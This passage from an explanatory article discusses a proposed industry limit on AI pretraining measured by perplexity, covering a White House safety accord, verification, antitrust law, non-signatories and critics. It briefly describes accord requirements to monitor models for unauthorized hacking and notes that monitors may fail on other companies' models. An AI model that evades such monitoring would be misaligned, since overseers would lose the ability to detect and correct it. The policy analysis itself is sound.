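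According to its title, the open letter has 1,386 signatories who work for frontier AI companies. That is strong evidence that many insiders are worried, but employees can't commit their employers. Amodei, who wrote his own essay, can commit his company, and Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported the idea. But thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." A company selling shares has legal reasons to write such a sentence, and investors could fairly read it to mean that nothing has changed.

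The White House accord is the only one of these documents that rival companies signed together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, including for unauthorized hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

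The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while one accepted far more risk than the other. The accord could still help developers agree on a common limit later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Altman said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals, so those meetings are one place where work on a limit might begin.

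### Who would check, and is it legal?

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal leaves open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it. A new kind of monitor could work well in one company's tests and fail on another company's models. If each developer judged for itself whether it had reached the milestone, the agreement would have the same weakness as a developer's own safety bar. Every signatory would also want to reach the milestone first.

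Checking the score is easier but still requires a lot of trust. An evaluator would need test data that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret, since a leaked test soon loses its value. It would need access to the base model rather than a number from the company. It would also have to confirm that the company had no better model elsewhere, which probably means inspecting records of how the company uses its chips. A limit on computing power might look simpler to verify, but one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

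Competition law could also prevent an agreement. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so a promise not to build a better product could be legally risky. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers would have a better case for a narrow technical standard that left them free to compete on everything else. They would be safer still if Congress passed an exemption or a government imposed the limit.

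### Developers who don't sign

A common limit binds only the companies that accept it. IBTimes Australia lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit as rivals that would have to agree. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a limit. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese.

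A limit can still be useful if developers outside the agreement are far enough behind. Suppose lower scores are better, the signatories stop at 0.70, and the best outsider is at 0.80 and improves by 0.05 a year. The agreement would give safety research two years before anyone passed the limit, or one year if the outsider improved by 0.10 a year. The signatories would probably abandon the limit somewhat earlier, as the outsider came close. They could also shorten the delay by publishing methods that the outsider copied.

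Broad participation still makes a large difference. In Gan's model of three racing labs, restraint by one lab reduced the risk of catastrophe far less than a common rule did. A limit covering two of the three would presumably reduce the risk by an amount somewhere in between.

### The case against a common limit

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump wants AI companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and its signers include Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia has a commercial reason to dislike a limit, since a cap on pretraining could reduce demand for its chips.

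Others argue that if one company or country slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Their model supports the argument only when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the rival has its own reason to slow down, because it also loses everything in a disaster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the next models are, and agreeing on a metric won't resolve it.

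Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A limit on log-perplexity would partly have the opposite effect by stopping the leaders and letting smaller developers catch up. But the required audits and secure facilities could cost a small company a far larger share of its revenue than they would cost Google. Established companies would also help to write the standard. A rule that applied only to developers close to the limit would reduce the advantage to established companies.

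Public responses to Pachocki's proposal have been friendlier than these arguments suggest, although they come mostly from people who already favored pacing. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. On 23 November, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from another lab. Microsoft has since published its score, but by the end of November no developer appeared to have accepted a limit, and OpenAI hadn't named one for itself.

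Anthropic may have been unable to answer freely. thezvi writes that the company was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December, following its share offering, and that if it published its scores, investors could ask in court why the prospectus had left them out. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of what models can do, but thezvi says it hasn't proposed a specific alternative measure.
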